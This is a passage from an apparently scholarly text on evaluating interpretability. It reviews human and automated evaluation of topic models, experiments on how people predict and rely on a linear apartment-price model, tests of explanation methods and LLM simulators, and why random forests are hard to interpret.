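Chang and colleagues compared three types of model. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the topics in a document as nearly independent of one another. The correlated topic model (CTM) also learns which topics tend to occur together. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest of the three, fits a separate mixture of topics to each document without assuming which mixtures are likely. The team trained each type with 50, 100 and 150 topics, first on 8,447 New York Times articles and then separately on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and held back a fifth of the documents from training. They grouped the tasks into jobs of ten, and eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each job.

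The table gives two measures of prediction on the held-out documents. The first number in each cell is the average log probability the model gave to a word, where closer to zero is better. The second is the average rank of the words that occurred, with the model's vocabulary sorted from most to least probable, so lower is better. The best values in each row are in bold.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
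|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | **−7.3214** / **784** | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
| New York Times | 100 | −7.2761 / 778 | **−7.2647** / **762** | −7.2834 / 785 |
| New York Times | 150 | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / **756** | **−7.2382** / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | **−7.5257** / 962 | −7.5332 / **937** | −7.5378 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4629 / 936 | **−7.4385** / **880** | −7.4748 / 952 |
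| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4266 / 930 | **−7.3872** / **852** | −7.4355 / 945 |

CTM had the best rank in five of the six comparisons and the best likelihood in three. Its largest lead over LDA in likelihood was with 150 topics on Wikipedia, and was equivalent to giving a word a probability of about 1 in 1,615 instead of 1 in 1,680.

CTM did worst with human judges. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM on topic log odds. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower model precision. This is good evidence that likelihood cannot substitute for a measure of interpretability, but weaker evidence that better prediction makes topics less interpretable, because there were only nine models per collection and the number of topics varied along with the likelihood.

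The test may also have been harder for CTM. Chang and colleagues point out that its topics are correlated, so an intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one on display. If a model has one topic for hospitals and another for health insurance, a word from the insurance topic is hard to spot among the hospital words. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, measured this effect for six other types of model. People did worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), and correcting for it left the overall ranking unchanged. CTM was not among the six, so it is still unknown how much of its poor result this effect explains.

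### What model precision measures

Word intrusion gives an objective measure, but the model determines which answer counts as correct. Model precision therefore measures how much people agree with the model about which words go together.

Finding the intruder is close to judging whether a topic makes sense, but not the same. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, collected ratings of how well the words in each of Chang and colleagues' topics fitted together. The ratings correlated with model precision at 0.90 or more when averaged over whole models, but only at about 0.65 for single topics. Raters gave high marks to a topic about business, but only a quarter of people found its intruder, because they picked "loch", an unrelated word that was part of the topic. Everyone found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", although the remaining words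 hardly form a topic.

The task also does not test whether a topic suits its intended use. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes a New York Times topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker". Only 23% of people found its intruder, yet the topic picks out the newspaper's property listings. People did equally badly on a topic typical of its death notices. Both topics would be useful to an analyst who wanted to remove such items before studying the news. Everyone found the intruder in a topic with "city", "mayor", "state", "officials" and "governor", from which the same analyst would probably learn very little. Someone studying political news would also want to keep names, but Chang and colleagues had removed all proper nouns from the texts because the task demanded too much general knowledge in early trials.

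### Coherence scores

Tests with people are slow and expensive for developers who want to compare hundreds of versions of a model. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic evaluation of topic coherence*, therefore looked for a formula that would reproduce human ratings. One of the simplest did well. It scores a topic by how often its words occur near each other in a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. The version that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words it is

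$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain the first word, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both. Suppose each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and both occur together in 0.5%. Chance alone would put them together in 0.01%, so they co-occur fifty times as often as expected, and NPMI is $\log 50 / \log 200 \approx 0.74$. It is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that only ever occur together. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

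Lau and colleagues added the denominator because the unnormalised score favours rare words. People gave full marks to both a topic about hormones and one about pop music, but the hormone topic's unnormalised score was far higher (0.61 against 0.37). The two topics' NPMI scores were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.56.

They also compared NPMI with model precision on Chang and colleagues' data. Averaged over whole models, the two correlated at 0.93 for Wikipedia and 0.87 for the New York Times. Each figure is based on only nine models, which weakens the case for using NPMI as a cheap replacement for human raters. For single topics the correlations were 0.56 and 0.63, while two halves of a group of human raters agreed with each other at about 0.75. Topic intrusion can also be automated. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports correlations of 0.88 and 0.87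 between the automatic and human scores of whole models.

Developers then largely stopped asking people to evaluate topics. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers on topic models that use neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. The correlations that justified NPMI came from older models, and neural models often use word representations that are mathematically close to NPMI. A model could therefore score well on NPMI without producing useful topics.

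To test this, Hoyle and colleagues trained LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and New York Times articles, with fifty topics each. They recruited at least fifteen raters per topic because they had calculated that the eight in the 2009 experiment were too few to detect differences between models reliably. D-VAE had clearly the best NPMI scores, averaging 0.256 over each topic's top five words on Wikipedia, against 0.156 for LDA. The human results were much closer. All three models scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on word intrusion, where D-VAE did better, and between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3 on ratings, where LDA did better.

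They also drew pairs of random sets of topics and treated each set as a model. Between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant under NPMI did not appear in the human scores, depending on the data and the reference collection. For $C_v$, a related coherence score, the lowest share was 19%. A developer who chooses the model with the higher coherence score will therefore often be relying on a difference that people would not notice.

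Part of the disagreement between human and automatic scores may arise because raters did not know some of the words. One D-VAE topic, about fungi, included "basidia" and "hyphae". People knew the words in D-VAE's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from raters who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between the models.

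Prouteau and colleagues came closer to testing real readers by recruiting philosophy students to judge topics from models trained on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Top2Vec had the best coherence scores but the worst word intrusion result, at 69%. BERTopic had the best word intrusion result, at 90%, despite the second-lowest coherence. In a new task, other students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two, and Top2Vec did best. The tests seem to measure different strengths, since Top2Vec's topics were easier to tell apart even though people often missed the intruders in them. However, the margins of error were wide, with only five students per task.

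### Language models as raters

Researchers have since begun to give the same tasks to large language models, as they do for features inside neural networks. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders in Hoyle and colleagues' topics, and people found 71.2%. But they often succeeded on different topics. ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of only 0.36 with people's, slightly below NPMI's best result of 0.40, while groups of people correlated with each other at 0.64. Rating topics was easier to automate than finding intruders in this case, as ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, against a ceiling of 0.65.

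Developers nevertheless use both tasks. *S2WTM* (2025) presents a new topic model and cites GPT-4's ratings and its success at finding intruders as evidence that the topics are good. *Similar but Not Redundant* (Denley, Nicol and Chantler, 2026) used GPT-4o's performance on the two tasks to check coherence scores on patents and court cases. NPMI and $C_v$ correlated positively with GPT-4o's results on one set of patents, but negatively or not significantly on the court cases. An older score, UMass, correlated positively throughout. These results cast further doubt on NPMI, but they are not yet a reason to trust UMass, because nobody checked GPT-4o's answers on these texts.

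More capable language models still need that check. In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) studied topics whose vocabulary changes over the years, for example from "desktop" and "software" to "smartphone" and "app". GPT-5.5 and three people judged whether each topic still had the same theme at the end. For topics from one topic model, GPT-5.5 agreed with the people fairly well on all three collections, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.72. For the other topic model, the correlations were 0.45, −0.09 and −0.19. Each correlation is based on only twenty topics, but the difference is large enough that good agreement on one topic model does not guarantee good agreement on another.

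### Tests closer to an analyst's work

Another response was to change the task. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) uses one based on how analysts sort documents into categories. A participant reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic and writes a label for it, then judges how well seven other documents fit the label and ranks them. A topic does well if these judgements match the share of each document that the model assigned to the topic. Unlike word intrusion, this test can detect a model that produces sensible keywords but attaches them to the wrong documents.

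LDA, by then over twenty years old, did at least as well as two newer models, and BERTopic did worst. BERTopic had come first on word intrusion with the philosophy students, though the texts and settings were different. NPMI did not predict how people's judgements ranked the topics, with correlations of −0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on summaries of US bills. The best language models judged individual documents about as well as a randomly chosen participant. One of these models can therefore replace one rater, but it cannot show disagreement between several raters, which is a common sign of a bad topic.

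Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, measured what people learned from the topics. Their 120 participants answered questions about a collection before and after exploring it with one of four tools. One question was about the actions US governments commonly take to manage land use, which nobody can learn from a single document. On average, participants gave better answers with tools that use a language model to write topics as short descriptions than with LDA, which presents topics as lists of words. But the language model tools' topics could be too general to teach people much about a specialised collection. For example, TopicGPT, one of these tools, divided two thousand science fiction stories into four topics.

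## House prices and film reviews: testing whether people can predict a model

The intruder tasks for topic models show whether people agree with a model about words and documents, but not whether they can predict what it will do. Simulatability tests measure that ability. The alien recipes and Friedler and colleagues' worksheets were simulatability tests, but their participants had the whole model in front of them and only had to run it. People who work with a model must also decide when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both prediction and reliance, and found that a model can be easy to predict without being easy to use well.

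### Apartment prices

They ran four experiments with 3,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One version of the model used only two of them:

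$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives a predicted price of $1,015,000. The other version used all eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only a box labelled "model", with arrows from the features it used.

The experiments were meant to test how people respond to the way a model is presented, so the two versions had to predict the same prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave both versions the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, fitted the other six coefficients separately, and rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000. They then chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions agreed. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices.

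In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the actual price. A comparison group did the same task without a model.

The last two apartments were included because the model overprices them. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, and both had too many bathrooms for their size. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.5 million.

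The table gives average results from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The first three rows cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between guess and model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
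| Gap between own estimate and actual price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
| Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment | $1.48m | $1.38m | $1.36m | $1.25m |

The two-feature model with visible coefficients was the easiest to predict. People missed its output by $132,000 on average, compared with about $235,000 across the other three groups. Seeing the coefficients helped when there were two, but people who saw all eight did worse than people who saw none.

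Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference ($155,000 against $151,000). People who had a model were off by roughly $235,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one, and every version of the model helped by about the same amount. The two-feature formula's errors on these ten apartments average about $178,000, so people would have done better still by copying its answers.

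People's stated confidence in the model was also a poor guide to how closely they followed it. The group with the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than the group with the hidden eight-feature model, but did not follow the model more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

The most surprising result came from the three-bathroom apartment, which the model priced much too high. People who saw the coefficients estimated about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.31 million for people who did not, although the researchers had expected the coefficients to help people catch the mistake. Results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. Estimates in the four groups differed from the model's price by similar amounts, but those of people who saw the coefficients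 were further from the apartment's actual sale price.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results held. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, people who saw the coefficients estimated $146,000 (two features) and $136,000 (eight features). People who did not see them estimated $132,000 and $122,000, respectively.

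### Why people missed the mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned anything about a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards advice they receive:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

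Here $u_1$ is the person's initial estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.15 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. On this measure too, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Relabelling the hidden model as a "human expert" also made no significant difference. This time, however, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

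Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the disadvantage disappeared. One is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from noticing an apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment on its own.

The other possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the real price. People who could see a two-feature model's coefficients guessed its prediction well, so their anchor was far too high. People with a hidden model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor. If this is right, people corrected the model less well because they had predicted it more accurately.

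The fourth experiment tested these explanations with 800 people and the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed the anchor. The two oddly laid-out apartments were the invented one from before and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.1 million. Half of the participants saw a red warning on these two apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

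Without the warning, the estimates of people who saw the coefficients were again closer to the inflated prices for both apartments, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, estimates improved and the groups no longer differed significantly.

This fits the overload account but does not establish it, because a warning that points out the problem should help people who missed it for any reason. For example, people might trust a model more once they can see how it works, and so check it less. Seeing the coefficients did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, which is some evidence against this alternative. But the researchers did not record where participants looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that the experiments cannot show what people were thinking.

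An earlier version of the paper suggests some remedies that would be easy to implement. A system could flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the coefficients until users ask for them.

It also points out that the researchers designed the traps by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model added $350,000 for an extra bathroom in any apartment, which would have been harder to discover if the model had been hidden. Inspecting the loan tree similarly revealed its odd treatment of new jobs. Seeing a model's internals can therefore help someone who is auditing it but distract someone who is using it on one case after another.

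The results come from lay people using one kind of model for one task. An estate agent, for example, might well notice a third bathroom regardless of what else was on the screen. Details of the models may also have affected the results. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for total rooms, to compensate for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken this for an error. Those with the two-feature model could see six features that it ignored, and may have thought it was missing something.

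### Interpretability as a latent property

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability is a latent property, which nobody can change or measure directly. Researchers can change factors that may affect it, such as the number of features, whether the model's internals are visible or the layout of the screen. They can then infer it by measuring outcomes that it may affect, such as how well people predict the model, follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. In the paper's words, interpretability "must be defined by people's behavior, not by what appeals to intuition".

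On this view, the number of features is a possible cause of understanding, not a measure of interpretability, and only an experiment can show whether it has the expected effect. The view also conflicts with the proposal from physics to define interpretability by a model's structure alone. A structural definition would give the two-feature model the same score whether or not people could see its coefficients, but people who saw them were much better at predicting the model than people who did not.

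The results also pose a problem for the latent-property view. Psychologists have reason to speak of a single intelligence because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Here, participants were best at predicting the visible two-feature model, followed it no more or less than the hidden eight-feature model, and were worst at correcting its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues allow that a factor may affect different outcomes in different ways. But in that case, a hospital or a bank could infer very little about which model its staff would use better from knowing which was "more interpretable". The researchers' practical advice, to change one factor at a time and measure the outcome that matters, does not depend on there being a single latent property.

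### Film reviews and incomes

The models so far have been simple enough to read, apart from some in Friedler and colleagues' worksheets. People usually rely on another algorithm to explain larger neural networks, and Hase and Bansal tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's output. One of their networks classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. The other used census data to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy.

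They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the network near one input with a simple linear model, and lists the features with the largest weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network will very probably keep its prediction.
- The prototype method uses a modified network that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one.
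- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction.
- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. Next they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the network's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

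Both tests measure an explanation by how much students improve from the first round to the second. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half of the inputs. Otherwise a student could have scored well by ignoring the network and judging whether the review was positive.

They collected 2,166 predictions, 1,103 in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. Without explanations, students were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census data. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to their accuracy. Each prediction counts once under its type of data and once under its type of test, and statistically significant results are in bold.

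| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME on census data was the only combination of method and data type with a clear gain when the two tests were combined. The prototype method helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test, perhaps because people could use its explanations only when the input was next to them. With twenty comparisons, though, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. The margins of error were also wide, at 8 to 13 points either way, so gains from several of the other methods may have gone undetected. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because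 no group got a second round without explanations.

One item from the counterfactual test illustrates what makes an explanation useful. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and students had to predict whether the rating would stay positive after "sucks" became "bothers" and a few other words changed. LIME's explanation gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one. The positive words were still there, so the prediction was likely to stay the same, and it did. Among students who saw LIME or prototype explanations for this item, the number who were right rose from three of six to five of six.

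The other item described a "bittersweet" film, which the network also rated as positive. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that prediction. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two more words. Because the explanation gave only a sufficient condition for a positive rating, and that condition no longer applied, it gave no indication of what the network would do, even if it was correct. The network rated the new version as negative, and only seven of thirteen students, across all the methods, predicted this.

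### Ratings and performance

Hase and Bansal's students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed them why the network made its prediction. On census data, LIME had the highest rating (5.4) and the largest gain in accuracy. The composite method had the second-highest rating (5.1) but almost no gain. On film reviews, LIME again had the highest rating but added only one point to accuracy.

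Averages for five methods are too few to show whether ratings predict success, so Hase and Bansal also checked individual answers in the counterfactual test. They estimated how much more likely a student was to be right after rating an explanation 5 instead of 4. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 percentage points less likely to 5.2 points more likely for film reviews, and from 2.6 points less likely to 5.3 more likely for census data. They therefore found no evidence that ratings predict success, but the intervals do not rule out a gain of five points per step, which would be large on a seven-point scale.

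In Lage and colleagues' experiments with alien recipes and medicines, by contrast, ratings of difficulty mostly followed response time. The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Lage and colleagues asked how hard the rules were to use, which people can judge from their own effort. Hase and Bansal asked whether an explanation showed the network's reasons. Students would have to know those reasons already to answer correctly, so their ratings may reflect plausibility instead. The researchers also compared ratings with different outcomes. Accuracy hardly varied with the complexity of the alien rules, so it is unclear whether ratings of difficulty would have predicted mistakes. Researchers can probably ask people whether a model is tiring to use, but they need a scored task to find out whether people have understood it.

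Results also depend on which task is scored. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* argues that predicting a model's output may be too hard after only a few examples. A person may have learned that certain words push the output in one direction without knowing how all the words in a text add up. The study's participants therefore also edited hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence in classifying them as genuine or fake. For a linear model, people who had seen the word weights during their training later lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on new reviews, compared with 5.9 points for people who had not, although the weights had not clearly helped them predict its output. For BERT, a neural network, popular explanations of single predictions did not help people edit, but the word weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did.

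### Language models in place of people

Hase and Bansal needed students for every test, and even 2,166 predictions left wide margins of error. Researchers have therefore begun to replace the students with language models, just as developers of topic models replaced human raters. In this method, called automated simulatability, a language model (the simulator) reads a description of a task, such as identifying people's professions from short biographies. It also reads some example biographies with another model's predictions, and explanations of that model. It then predicts the other model's output for new biographies, and researchers compare its score with and without the explanations.

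Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a simulator can score well while making little use of the explanations. They repeated and extended ConSim, a procedure Poché and others introduced in 2025. Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four simulators, but the pattern was reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

Their likely explanation is that the simulator mostly does the task itself. It reads a biography, decides that the person is a dentist, and answers "dentist" without considering what the other model would say. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the other model was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Yet on several data sets, simulators scored above 0.7 with nothing but the task description and the names of the categories. To reach 0.7, a simulator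 that matches all of the other model's correct answers must also match 40% of its errors:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Presumably the two models tend to make the same mistakes on misleading texts. Whatever the cause, explanations cannot have affected the score, because the simulator had not seen any.

Other results suggest the same thing. On one collection of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label nearly every time, with or without explanations. In one comparison of professions, one method described the model's concept of a dentist with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it, yet the two methods had the same average score. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator found it harder to work out the answer alone. Explicitly telling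 the simulator to imitate the other model generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues say that these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations altogether.

As a countermeasure, ConSim already replaced category names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator then cannot just answer "surgeon", because it first has to work out which label stands for surgeons. But an explanation can reveal which label that is. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that only names the category behind each label, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It contains no information about how the model distinguishes surgeons from dentists, yet it beat every real concept-based method in the comparison.

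They recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every such test, and using several simulators, more of the model's errors, and tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve alone. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. A more capable language model might follow an explanation more carefully, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.

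### Validating each metric against a task

Similarly, hardly anyone has checked whether scores computed without people or simulators predict what people can do. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. In this small sample, 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, only 35% had used quantitative metrics, and 12% had run a study with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that those metrics matter for real work.

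Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation". Researchers would first choose a task, such as finding errors in a model, and the people who have to do it. They would then measure how well these people perform with different explanations, and check whether a metric that needs no human participants predicts the result. If it does, they can use the metric alone for that task. They would also test whether a property such as brevity or stability is desirable for each task, rather than assume it. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this as a cheaper complement to studies with people, not a full replacement.

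The apartment experiments show why a metric has to be validated for a specific task. For models with visible coefficients, the number of features is a useful metric of how well people can predict the model, since their guesses were off by $132,000 with two features and $261,000 with eight. But it is not a useful metric of how well people catch an overpriced apartment. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw all eight. Choosing the smaller model to help people notice errors would, if anything, have made them slightly worse at it.

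Validation also takes more work than it may appear to, because it can go out of date. This happened to the coherence score NPMI when developers of topic models turned to neural networks. A metric validated for one kind of model would need a new study with people before anyone relied on it for another.

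## Random forests: what a single tree says about the whole

Some well-known judgements about interpretability are not based on any metric. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) compares decision trees with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. It measures accuracy by error rates on ten data sets, but it rates interpretability with letter grades, giving a tree an A+ and a forest an F.

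Breiman supports the A+ with a story. To find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, he grew a large decision tree from court records and explained it to the state's judges on an overhead projector. One split separated out District N, where delays were longer. On the way out, one judge said to another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had evidently understood that split, but it also confirmed something the judge already believed, and we can't tell from the story how much of the rest of the tree anyone understood. Breiman supports the F by arguing that working out how a hundred trees arrived at a vote would be "a Herculean task".

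To grow a forest, the algorithm draws a new random sample of the training data for each tree and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each node. Each tree predicts a class for a new case, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. If the target is a number, such as a price, the forest outputs the average of the trees' predictions. Because the trees differ, many of their errors cancel out.

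The table shows what percentage of test cases each model got wrong in Breiman's comparison. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how far the forest cut the tree's error rate:

| Data set | Tree's errors (%) | Forest's errors (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
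| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |

For the first five data sets, Breiman held out a random tenth of the data, repeated this 100 times and averaged the errors. The other five came with separate test sets. The forest had a lower error rate than the single tree on all ten, though the difference on the diabetes data was only about one percentage point. On the shuttle data, the error rates correspond to one mistake by the forest and nine by the tree among 14,500 test cases. Breiman gave trees a B for prediction and forests an A+, and concluded that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict.

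The same table shows a limit on what a single tree can reveal about a forest. On the letters data, the tree was wrong on about 12.4% of the test cases and the forest on about 3.4%. The two must therefore have given different answers on at least 9% of them, or 450 of the 5,000 letters. Even someone who understood the tree perfectly would have been wrong at least that often if they had used it to predict the forest's answers. A tree from inside the forest would probably have differed from the forest's vote more often, because it would have been grown with a random subset of the features at each node, whereas this tree could use all of them.

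### Why one tree is weak evidence

Trees are also unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. A tree-growing algorithm picks the best split for the top node, divides the data, and repeats this within each part. If two splits are nearly tied at the top, removing a few records can change which one the algorithm picks, and every later split is then based on different groups of cases.

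Suppose the bank leaves out 25 of its 1,000 records and grows another loan tree. The new tree might start with time in the job instead of debts, and predict just as well. A loan officer who read only the first tree would disagree with one who read only the second about whether debts matter most. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect.

Trees in a forest are likely to differ much more than these two. Each tree is usually trained on a random sample, drawn with replacement and as large as the original data, which leaves out about 37% of the records. The random choice of features at each node adds more variation. A forest's accuracy depends on these differences, but they also make a randomly chosen tree a poor guide to the rest.

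### Three trees and a vote

Even a reader who has every tree may not see what the forest does. Suppose a bank records three yes/no facts about each applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: low debts ($x_1$), no missed payments ($x_2$), and at least six months in the job ($x_3$). An ensemble has three trees. Each one tests a single fact and predicts repayment if the answer is yes. The majority decides, so the ensemble computes

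$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1+x_2+x_3 \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each tree is very easy to read, but none of them contains the rule that the bank applies, which is "at least two of three".

A person who reads only the first tree would conclude that the decision depends only on debts. This gives the right answer for six of the eight possible applicants. It fails for (1,0,0), who has only low debts, and for (0,1,1), who has everything except low debts. Reading a second tree doesn't help on average. The two trees agree for four of the eight applicants, which settles the vote. For the other four, the third tree decides, and a guess about its vote will be right half the time, so the average is again six out of eight.

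The ensemble predicts repayment for the applicant (1,1,0). Low debts and a clean payment record together guarantee that prediction, because they produce two votes for repayment whatever the applicant's time in the job. Neither fact is enough alone, because the other two trees could outvote the one that uses it. The short time in the job guarantees a vote for default, so combining it with either of the other facts leaves the vote tied at one each. The smallest set of inputs that fixes the ensemble's prediction for this applicant therefore contains two inputs, whereas one input is always enough to fix the prediction of a single tree.

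A single tree can express the vote exactly, but it needs five tests and six end points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that finds the smallest single tree whose output matches a real forest's for every possible input. Finding this tree is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest on every input is NP-hard.

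The equivalent single tree can also be too big to read. With 21 one-question trees instead of three, the smallest equivalent tree has 705,432 end points, because it needs a separate branch for almost every combination of answers that leaves the vote undecided. The rule is still just "at least eleven of twenty-one". So a forest may follow a simple rule that a reader could not see in either its individual trees or an exact single tree.

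### Choosing a representative tree

Most researchers settle for an approximate interpretation of a random forest. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, reviewed 59 papers proposing ways to interpret forests. They point out that the procedure for growing a forest is easy to understand, but going through all of its deep trees is complicated, if not impossible. A popular approximation is to pick one tree to represent the rest.

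Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012), in *Identifying representative trees from ensembles*, wanted doctors to have a single tree to consult, and proposed choosing the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. They defined the distance between two trees in three main ways. One compares which features the trees use:

$$d_0 = \frac{\text{number of features that only one of the two trees uses}}{\text{number of features in the data}}$$

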